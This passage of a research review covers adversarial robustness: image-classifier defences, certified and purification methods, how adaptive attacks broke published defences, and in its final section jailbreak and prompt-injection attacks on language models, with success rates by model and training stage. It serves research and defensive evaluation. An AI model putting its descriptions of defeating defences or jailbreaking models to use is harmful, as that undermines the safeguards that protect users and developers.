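per unit of perturbation, for inputs with a length of about 1. A network needs only about n parameters to fit the points, but with p = n the rate is √d. To bring it down to a constant, the network needs about nd parameters. For CIFAR-10 that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million.

The law assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the network fits part of that noise. It also assumes that the inputs have the concentration property used in the inevitability theorems, and that the weights aren't extremely large. Under these conditions, it holds for any architecture and training method. But it gives only a necessary condition, so a network can be large enough to satisfy it and still be fragile.

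The assumption about noise matters most. When 10% of the labels on Nakkiran's black and white images were wrong, the network stayed robust until it had fitted the wrong labels. The law doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit them. This is probably why networks with a few hundred million parameters can train on hundreds of millions of generated images, for which nd would be around a trillion, and still become more robust.

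Larger networks are more robust when there is enough data. Three networks from a 2021 paper, all listed on RobustBench, were trained with 100 million generated images. The smallest, an 18-layer ResNet, has a robust accuracy of 58.50%, compared with 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for the largest, a WideResNet-70-16.

### The record since 2018

To keep its scores reliable, RobustBench accepts only defences that use no randomness or internal optimisation when making predictions and have generally non-zero gradients. The table shows the main steps on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, dated by publication.

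| Date | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Training against PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Late 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | Larger network and extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | Better data augmentation | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Mid-2023 | 50 million diffusion-model images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
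| Late 2023 | Modified architecture, same amount of generated data | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Mid-2024 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The record rose by almost 22 points between 2018 and October 2020, but by less than 8 points in the nearly four years after that. The mid-2024 entry from Bartoldson and colleagues was still first in April 2026. The newest papers on the list were from 2024, so the record may have stalled partly because fewer researchers are submitting to it.

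Bunzel ranks another network first, with 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an added step called MeanSparse, which replaces activations close to their average with the average itself. Robust accuracy drops to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse, under an attack that computes gradients using a smooth substitute for the added step. MeanSparse also seemed to raise an earlier network's robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the stronger attack reduced it to 68.94%.

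Robust accuracy is much lower on harder tasks. The best CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench reaches 42.66%. On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation budget is only half as large, the 30 models in Bunzel's comparison average 46.7%. ImageNet research has concentrated on architecture as well as data. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that small architectural changes, above all to how the network first processes the image, improved robustness to L∞ attacks. The changes helped even more against L1 and L2 attacks, which the networks hadn't seen in training.

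### Forecasting the effect of more compute

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether scale alone could fix the remaining failures. They did 238 training runs on CIFAR-10, using eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters and up to 100 million generated images per run. The images came from seven generator settings, whose quality they measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID is lower when the statistics of the generated images are closer to those of real ones, and it ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65 across the settings.

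To these results they fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. The main one is

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow. E′ is a floor that neither can lower. B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the images, and both are proportional to a power of (1 + FID), so better images lower the floor itself. The formula also predicted the losses for two image generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

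Training takes about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations (FLOPs), where N is the network's size and D is the amount of data, compared with the usual estimate of 6 · N · D for language models. Part of the difference comes from the attacks and from image networks reusing each weight at many positions in the picture. With good images, the formula implies that network size and data should grow at about the same rate. Earlier record holders used networks too large for their data. With the same compute as the previous leading method, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for one of 267 million. The same analysis, applied to a larger budget of more than 10²¹ FLOPs, led to the record network.

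But the predicted gains from further scaling are small. Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, about where Bartoldson and colleagues place human performance. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

That number extrapolates beyond the data by a factor of about four billion, since the largest run behind the fit used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs by the formula above. The plateau also depends on including a floor in the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues tried a simpler fit without one, and for one image generator it predicted a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ FLOPs. For the same generator, the formula with a floor predicted 0.61 at that point, and its floor of 0.56 rules out a loss of 0.50 at any scale.

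The two fits agree well enough over the next few orders of magnitude of compute to support the weaker conclusion that using more compute with the same methods brings slow and expensive progress. The forecast doesn't cover better methods. Bartoldson and colleagues themselves matched the previous record with 20% less compute, and they call for more efficient algorithms and better architectures.

### When the attacked image no longer shows its label

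A limit near 90% would be odd if every attacked image still clearly showed its original object. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified each attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the clean versions.

The people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, 25% lower than their accuracy on the clean versions. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The corresponding figure for GPT-4 is 85.31%.

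An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Most of the invalid images showed nothing clearly. For the other 39%, or about 280 images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The attack might, for example, have made a horse look like a different animal.

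This qualifies both sides of the dispute about accuracy. Some CIFAR-10 photographs lie within 8/255 of a picture that people assign to another class, although no two photographs in Yang and colleagues' data were anywhere near that close. A classifier can't keep the original label for such a picture and also agree with people. But these photographs make up less than 3% of the test set, or about 7% with the unclear images included, which is too few to explain why more than a quarter of the attacks succeed.

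The study probably overstates the problem somewhat. The raters saw the attacked version of each image first, so they may have done better on the clean version partly because they had seen the picture before. Three raters from the research team are also a small and unusual sample. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so a small change can hide an object in one. Bartoldson and colleagues say the effect on other benchmarks needs further study.

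One proposal is to remove the invalid images from the benchmark. Doing so raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but it also raises people's estimated accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Invalid images therefore explain why a perfect score is out of reach, but the gap between networks and people has some other cause.

The close match between the human figure and the predicted plateau may be a coincidence. The human figure comes from attacks on one network, and attacks on a more robust network might produce different images. Bartoldson and colleagues also acknowledge that the images were not made to fool the raters directly.

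### A cause or a symptom?

The min-max objective penalises wrong answers within the perturbation budget but doesn't directly target any of the proposed causes. Gradient descent could reduce the penalty by hiding the network's gradients from the attack without making the network robust. But the leading networks' scores hold up under AutoAttack, so hidden gradients aren't the main explanation for those scores.

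There is good evidence that adversarial training changes what networks rely on. Crawford and colleagues found that the smallest perturbation that altered the features a network used was about four times as large after adversarial training as after ordinary training. The meaningful input gradients of adversarially trained networks are further evidence of this. Adversarial training also changes the amount of superposition and shrinks the perceptual manifold, though either change could be a by-product.

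In that sense, adversarial training acts on a cause, the network's reliance on fragile patterns, but not on the reasons for that reliance. The patterns are still in the data and still predict the label, and networks trained by gradient descent still learn them when nothing penalises this. Crawford and colleagues saw networks learn them even in ordinary training on robustified images.

The penalty also applies only to the perturbations that the designer chose. An adversarially trained network loses half or more of its accuracy to fog, while an ordinary one loses about a fifth. The better average on other corruptions suggests that some of the benefit carries over, but training that taught networks to judge images as people do should help with fog too, so the network has learned something narrower than human vision.

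## Can other architectures or training objectives avoid the weakness?

Adversarial training changes the images a network learns from but not its design. Other researchers have changed the design, how images enter the network, or what the network learns to predict. Some of these approaches come with a mathematical guarantee. The evidence for the others is that attacks on them failed, but most did badly once someone attacked them properly.

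### Networks whose scores can't change quickly

A function is K-Lipschitz if changing its input by a length r never changes its output by more than K·r. Suppose the sign of a score f(x) decides between two classes. To change the answer, an attacker has to bring the score to zero, which takes an L2 perturbation of at least

|f(x)| / K

With K = 1 and a score of 0.3, no perturbation shorter than 0.3 can change the predicted class. With more than two classes, the same calculation is repeated for the winning class against each of the others, and the smallest radius is the one guaranteed.

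A low Lipschitz constant K limits the steepness that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples. It also limits how much a network can rely on fragile patterns. If a perturbation of length 0.1 can reverse a pattern, the reversal changes a 1-Lipschitz score by at most 0.1, so the network can't base a confident answer on that pattern alone.

Computing K exactly for a network is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so designers multiply together a bound for each layer. If each of 20 layers has a bound of 1.2, the product is about 38, and the certified radius is about 38 times smaller than it would be with K = 1, even though the network's output may never change that fast. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each has a bound of exactly 1, and so does any product of them.

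Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*, when most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million. They replaced convolutions, the small sliding filters used in most image networks, because they proved that a filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the picture (and possibly reverses its sign). Their network instead mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some of its activations one step in each direction. The table gives their best results, which used generated training images for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet.

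| Data set | L2 budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The certified accuracies in the last column are lower bounds, so no future attack can reduce them. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Ilyas and colleagues scored 82.5% at 0.25 and 70.9% at 0.5 under PGD, but those figures are upper bounds because a stronger attack could reduce them. The true difference between the two networks may therefore be smaller than it looks.

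The budgets are also small. To cover every change of up to 8/255 per value on CIFAR-10, a certificate needs an L2 radius of 1.74, four times the largest CIFAR-10 budget in the table. On ImageNet, an L2 budget of 1 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about two thirds of one brightness step.

Certification does improve with scale. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy at a budget of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% by making the layers four times as wide. On the full data set at 36/255, though, the two-billion-parameter network, trained without generated images, scored only half a point higher than an earlier 86-million-parameter network that had reached 40.7% with them. On CIFAR-10, a larger network trained without generated images had higher clean accuracy than a smaller one but lower certified accuracy at 108/255 (43.3%, down from 45.9%). Hu and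 colleagues attribute the drop to the same overfitting that affects adversarial training.

### Voting under random noise

Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee for any classifier. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to the image many times, typically 1,000 or more, runs the classifier on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if p is above one half, no L2 perturbation shorter than

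R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58.

The formula comes from the worst arrangement of the classes, in which a flat boundary separates the winning class from everything else. If an attacker moves the image a distance r towards that boundary, the winning class's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half at r = R. No other arrangement makes the share fall faster.

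Noise also makes faint patterns less useful. Noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.25 in every direction mostly hides a pattern that differs by only 0.1 between classes, so a network trained on noisy images gains little by learning that pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues found training on noise useless against attacks in their experiment, but they did not combine it with a vote.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence. Even if the network gives all 1,000 copies the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.993, which limits R to 0.62 at σ = 0.25. A radius of 1.74 would require much stronger noise. At σ = 1, a p of 0.96 would be enough, but noise as large as the whole range of pixel values obscures most of the picture.

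### How a weak defence can look strong

If a defence has no certificate, the evidence that it works is only as good as the attacks used to test it. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest of 16 levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to find adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can often find them by calculating gradients as if the rounding step were not there.

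Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced obfuscated gradients to three features of defences and gave attackers a general way around each. Some defences use steps with no useful derivative, such as rounding, which an attacker can replace with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. Others are random, so a single gradient describes only one of many versions of the network, and the attacker has to average over many random draws. Others run such long computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes, which the attacker can avoid with a change of variables.

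They then tested nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018 that were said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. On CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, four of the seven kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, one of the two defences that didn't mask gradients, kept 47%.

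Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of gradient masking: one large step works better than many small ones, attacks that use no gradients beat those that do, random search finds errors that PGD missed, or allowing larger perturbations doesn't help the attacker. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences mask gradients without showing the usual signs. The absence of these signs therefore doesn't prove that a defence is sound, although other researchers had begun to treat it as proof.

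By 2020, researchers who proposed a new defence nearly always tested it with an adaptive attack they had designed themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, chosen to illustrate different ideas, and cut the accuracy of all of them well below the published figures. Most were no more robust than an undefended network. The attacks needed no new techniques. Many of the original researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

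One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the input then switch many units on and off, and the scores change so erratically that the gradient is useless to an attacker, as the designers intended. The method addresses none of the proposed causes of adversarial examples and only makes them harder to find. Tramèr and colleagues also found that several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the weak attack used in training had missed the worst perturbations.

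### Learning what images look like

An ordinary classifier learns only what separates the labels. A generative classifier models the images in each class and chooses the class c with the highest p(x|c) · p(c), where p(x|c) is the probability of image x under the model for that class. Because the model has to account for the whole image, it should depend less on a few shortcuts. It could also report that an image resembles none of its classes. But this objective doesn't stop the estimated probabilities from changing steeply when the image changes slightly. A generative classifier was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

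Purification tries to remove the perturbation from the input and leaves the classifier unchanged. The usual method adds noise to the image, which should mask the perturbation, and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, which should return an image similar to its training data. If this works, it removes changes along directions in which natural images hardly vary, such as those where leftover weights make the classifier vulnerable.

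Adding more noise helps only up to a point. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) gives results for an earlier purifier at three noise levels. Going from the lowest to the middle level raised robust accuracy from 40.63% to 48.24%. At the highest level, robust accuracy dropped back to 41.67% and clean accuracy fell from about 73% to 61.71%, because the noise had begun to destroy the object as well as the adversarial perturbation.

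On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same paper reports robust accuracies of 81.45% and 88.40% for two existing purifiers and 89.07% for its own, which is 15 points above the record for adversarial training. However, the attack used to measure these accuracies calculates gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that this approximation is fair for blurring or JPEG compression but poor for diffusion models, which alter even clean images considerably.

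Better gradients require a lot of computation, because removing the noise can take several hundred steps. *NADD* (2026), which presents another diffusion purifier, warns that one common shortcut overstates robust accuracy. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), re-evaluations found that researchers had overestimated the benefit of diffusion purification, with robust accuracy of 45.83% in one of them.

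*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much measured robustness can depend on the attack. A first attack on a diffusion purifier, with perturbations of up to 8/255, left its accuracy at 69% because the attack never obtained useful gradients. A second took two days on two data-centre chips, and by a worst-case measure only 14.1% of 64 initially correct images were still classified correctly. The sample is tiny and the papers' figures aren't directly comparable, but every stronger attack substantially lowered the estimate of robustness.

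Purification may also fail to remove the effect of a perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that few regions returned to the clean response. Many more were smoothed so that perturbations all pushed the output in the same direction. An attacker could exploit any such direction that leads to another class.

### Designs borrowed from human vision

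Some researchers have tried to make machine perception more like human perception by imitating the visual system. Front ends modelled on the visual cortex replace a network's first layers with fixed filters that respond to edges of particular sizes and orientations, often with added randomness. Randomness is a known source of gradient masking, so any robustness these front ends seem to add needs careful checking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) lists biologically inspired processing among the ideas that had already failed as defences.

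They were re-evaluating a more ambitious design from Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). Fort and Lakshminarayanan argued that people learn to recognise objects from a stream of changing views, with small eye movements and varying sharpness, whereas a network learns from single, sharp pictures. Their network receives four copies of each CIFAR image at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each with its own noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour.

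They also used the network's inner layers. When an attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, the activations in earlier layers often still match a dog. They trained a small classifier on each of many layers and combined the answers with a rule called CrossMax, which prevents one very confident layer from overriding the rest.

Suppose four layers give "dog" a score of 2 and "car" a score of 0, but an attacker has made a fifth layer give "dog" 0 and "car" 20. A plain average gives 1.6 for "dog" and 4 for "car", so the attacker wins by fooling one layer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. "Dog" then has four scores of 0 and one of −20, and "car" has one of 0 and four of −2. CrossMax next subtracts each class's highest score across the layers. Both are 0, so the scores don't change. Finally, it takes the third-highest score for each class,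 which is 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so "dog" wins.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without any adversarial training, measured under AutoAttack at 8/255. With light adversarial training, the figures rose to 78% and 51%, which would have been records. Adversarial perturbations against the network also looked like parts of the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that a network whose adversarial perturbations make sense to people will also be robust, and the results seemed to confirm this.

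Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with the published code and attacked 100 test images at 8/255. Each row after the second adds one improvement to the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with many steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Plain average in place of CrossMax when computing gradients | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
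| Further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest early drop in accuracy came from computing the attack with a plain average in place of CrossMax. CrossMax's output for a class depends on one layer's score at a time, and that layer changes during the attack, so the gradient keeps changing direction. With a plain average, every layer contributes to the gradient, and the resulting perturbations also fool the original defence.

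In the first version of the re-evaluation, each round of the attack mistakenly measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so after 20 rounds a pixel value could have moved by as much as 160/255. Fort (2025) documented the mistake in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, and Zhang and colleagues corrected it. The numbers in the table come from the corrected version.

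Fort reported a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence that used 54 layers. Anything near 20% would still be less than half the original claim. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the larger networks or those with adversarial training, because the models and their training code weren't public.

Fort also objected to how benchmarks count failures. He argued that if an attack changes what people see, it makes little sense to score it as a failure of the network. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images, a house that the defence took for a road and a sea that it took for a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most people agreed with the network. The point is fair, but two images are too few to show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that some but not all of their successful perturbations were recognisable.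 In Bartoldson and colleagues' much larger check, on a different network, people shared the network's wrong answer in only about a tenth of successful attacks.

The re-evaluation shows that meaningful perturbations do not imply robustness. Adversarially trained networks usually have meaningful gradients, but this defence and an earlier one, ME-Net, also had them and were still easy to fool.

### Acting on interference, compression or dimension

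None of these designs was intended to reduce superposition or the size of the perceptual manifold. Salvatore and colleagues note that none of their 18 networks was explicitly trained to lower the manifold's dimension.

Dimension alone might be a poor training target. Salvatore and colleagues also compared the main directions of variation in a network's samples with those in natural images, and the match was hardly better than chance, even for robust networks. Penalizing dimension could therefore produce a network that accepts fewer images but still accepts the wrong ones.

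Interference might be easier to reduce by changing how later layers read the features than by making the layers wider. Shi and colleagues review results showing that, for a single linear readout to work for every combination of active features, a layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number of active features. With sparse optimisation, which searches for the smallest set of features that explains the activations, the width only has to grow roughly in proportion to that number. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 100 active features would take 10,000 dimensions with a linear readout and 100 with sparse optimisation. But sparse optimisation works only while few features are active, and an attacker can activate many of them slightly, so a width that is enough for clean images may not be enough under attack.

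The networks that Hu and colleagues built come closest to a practical test of the compression explanation. Their orthogonal layers don't shrink any direction, so almost all the compression happens in the last steps. These networks are more robust than ordinary ones, but they also have a strict limit on how fast their scores change, and the experiments don't separate the effect of that limit from the effect of compressing late.

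### The case for optimism

Optimists think current networks fail because of particular design choices that could be changed. Fort and Lakshminarayanan observe that most gains in robustness came from adversarial training, while researchers paid comparatively little attention to the network's architecture and even less to how it is taught the task. If networks fail because they learn from isolated images with one label each, a richer way of teaching them could help without researchers having to list every possible attack.

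Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli make a related argument from geometry. They believe they have found the basic reason for adversarial examples and hope it will lead to methods that solve the problem "once and for all". Knowing the cause gives designers something to aim for besides a better score under attack. Theory offers some support for this, since in simple models, small changes such as finer labels or Min and Vidal's modified neurons turn a fragile solution into a robust one. Human vision suggests that a robust solution also exists for photographs.

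Hu and colleagues are optimistic because they see their results as evidence that certified robustness can benefit from scale, as other areas of machine learning have. They propose training on large sets of captioned images next.

These researchers have different standards for progress. Salvatore and colleagues would require at least that a network's perceptual manifolds have about as few dimensions as human categories. Fort wants networks that agree with people under attack, including on pictures where the attack has changed what people see. Hu and colleagues measure progress by certified accuracy.

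### The sceptics' reply

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that small perturbations of images are about as simple as a security problem can be. The attacker's goal is clear, the limit on the perturbation is a number, and gradients give an efficient way to search for attacks. Yet after a decade of research the problem is still largely unsolved, and many evaluations still lack rigour. The paper is mainly about language models, where they expect all of this to be harder. Zhang and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote *Position*, say that defences with neither a certificate nor adversarial training "all end up broken without exception".

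These researchers don't rule out new designs. Tramèr and colleagues say they aren't claiming that the techniques they broke have no merit, and Zhang and colleagues note that adversarial training revived ideas that others had tried and wrongly dismissed. But they want much stronger evidence than an appealing story about human vision or interpretable gradients, or a good score under AutoAttack. Against the CIFAR-100 ensemble, AutoAttack succeeded only 52% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 85% of the time.

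Rando and colleagues would accept progress on narrow, formally defined problems where researchers can measure results reliably and build on one another's work. They distinguish making failures rarer on average from withstanding the worst case, and they see little improvement in how well language models withstand the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a reason to care about the worst case even without an attacker. A network that beats people on ordinary accuracy can do no better than random guessing under attack, far worse than the least informed person, so robustness measures a kind of progress that accuracy doesn't.

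Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences before attacking them and reported on all of them, so the record of broken defences is not just a result of failed attacks going unpublished. In all but one case, the researchers who proposed the defence acknowledged that the attacks worked. The same few researchers wrote most of the audits, but they released their code, so other people can find mistakes such as the one Fort found.

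The record of broken defences is a strong reason to distrust a new defence that only its inventors have attacked. It's a weaker reason to expect every future design to fail, because many of those defences didn't act on a plausible cause of the weakness. Some, like k-winners-take-all, were built to obstruct the attacker's search. The multi-scale ensemble is stronger evidence that future designs will fail, since its designers started from a definite hypothesis about the cause and it still lost most of its apparent robustness. The certified networks are the best evidence that a design can succeed, because they limit something that makes networks fragile and a better attack can't lower their scores. So far, though, those scores apply to perturbations well below the usual size limit.

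## Do the explanations carry over to language models and game-playing systems?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, whose inputs can change by tiny amounts and whose answers come from a fixed list. A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes the model do something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material, such as a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else.

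### What changes when the input is text

A pixel value can move from 0.500 to 0.501, but no word is that close to another. An attacker has to swap or add tokens, and a reader can see them. The requirement that remains is that the change should leave the right answer as it was. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, write the goal of adversarial training in this more general form, as minimising the average of

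max over t in T of L(θ, t(x), y)

where T is the set of all changes that preserve the correct answer y. For images, T is usually a small region around x. For text, nobody can list T, so developers train against the attacks they know and attackers look for others.

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can vary continuously. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested an attacker who can set some embeddings directly, as if they were pixels. The attack succeeded almost every time when the attacker controlled enough embeddings and their magnitude was unlimited. But the embeddings grew to more than 1,000 times their normal magnitude, so the perturbations were not small, and ordinary users can't set embeddings directly.

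Researchers have no agreed perturbation budget for text either. They count added tokens, queries to the model or search steps. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting the attacker's arithmetic operations, so that simple tricks and compute-heavy searches can be compared on one scale. A success rate after ten attempts doesn't distinguish a model that fails on the first attempt from one that fails only on the tenth.

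There is often no single correct answer to whether a language model's reply breaks the rules, and human raters in Zaremba and colleagues' study often disagreed. The study's automated attacker rewrote harmful requests until the obvious bad intent was gone, so answering the new version might not break any rule. A similar problem arises when an attacker alters a picture of a dog until people see a bird.

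### Which explanations have a counterpart

Superposition has a clear counterpart in language models. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, uses 4,096 numbers to score more than 128,000 possible next tokens, so the tokens' directions must overlap. If these directions, about 31 per dimension, were spread evenly, an attacker who could adjust every feature slightly could move one token's score about √31, or 5.6, times as far as without overlap. An attacker who can only type text has less freedom, because each token changes many features at once by amounts the attacker doesn't choose.

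Stevinson and colleagues tested the link between overlap and attacks only in toy networks and image classifiers. Shi and colleagues review work that uses superposition to explain how loss falls as open language models get wider. That work is evidence about how these models store tokens, but it doesn't show that attackers exploit the overlap.

Salvatore and colleagues think it likely that, for any next token, exponentially many meaningless sequences make a language model predict it, much as an image classifier accepts vast sets of noise images as cats. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ strings of ten tokens, so even if only one in 10⁴⁰ had the effect an attacker wanted, about 100 billion would work. They cite an attack that uses such sequences, but the claim that there are exponentially many is a conjecture, and they measured only image networks and CLIP.

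Fragile patterns should exist in text too. Ilyas and colleagues' definition carries over if a set of permitted edits replaces the limit on ‖δ‖. For example, a spam filter might learn that emails about meetings are rarely spam. This is true of ordinary email, but a spammer can exploit it by mentioning a meeting. Repeating Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment with attacked emails could show whether attacks on such a filter exploit real regularities in email.

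Transfer between models is weaker evidence. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested strings optimised against one open model on another, Qwen3-8B, and the strings succeeded 15% of the time. The two models therefore seem to share some weaknesses, although Qwen3-8B might have answered some of those requests without the strings.

### Model size and adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) avoided most of the ambiguity by turning language models into classifiers. They used two families of open models: Pythia, which was built for research, and the more capable Qwen2.5. They gave each model a new last layer and trained it on 20,000 examples of a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The main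 attack used gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of a text. It succeeded if the model classified the original text correctly but the altered text incorrectly.

Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Ren and colleagues in which models trained with more compute did worse on jailbreak benchmarks.

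Adversarial training had a much clearer effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues created 200 more attacked texts against the current model, then trained it on a mix of 1,000 clean and attacked texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and later rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean texts usually held steady or rose, whereas adversarially trained image classifiers usually lose some. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute overall, because each round took more.

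The protection depended partly on where the attacker put the added string. All the models had trained on strings at the end of the text. When the string was placed 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. No model reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning. Adversarially trained image classifiers are also weak against kinds of perturbation they didn't train on.

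Howe and colleagues also asked whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra compute. If D is the compute spent on adversarial training, the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate grows roughly as Dˢ. The exponent s was below 1 at every model size they studied. With s = 0.5, for example, doubling D would multiply the compute needed for an attack by only 1.4. But at the same D, larger models took more compute to attack, and if this continues, the defender could eventually have the advantage. The defender also benefits from a difference that the exponent doesn't include, since a developer does the training once while this attacker has to spend compute again on every text.

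Ehghaghi and colleagues tested models that write answers. They used 200 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and three kinds of attack: a gradient search, a second language model that rewrites the request, and ready-made templates. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded within ten steps, as judged by another language model.

| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
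|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 3, before any fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferences | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 36% | 98% | 86% |
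| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Larger models were more resistant to the gradient search, the attack that used the most compute, but hardly more resistant to the attacks that used little. The gradient search needed 20 times as much compute to reach a 50% success rate against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest. But the largest model has 14 times as many parameters, and every step of the search runs the model, so much of that increase comes from running a bigger network.

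The Tulu 3 results are stronger evidence against the idea that further training makes a model safer. Its developers released a version after each stage of training, and the version trained only on example answers was the hardest to attack. The later stages removed part of that protection. Extra safety training made Qwen3 harder to jailbreak by rewriting the prompt but much easier to jailbreak by gradient search.

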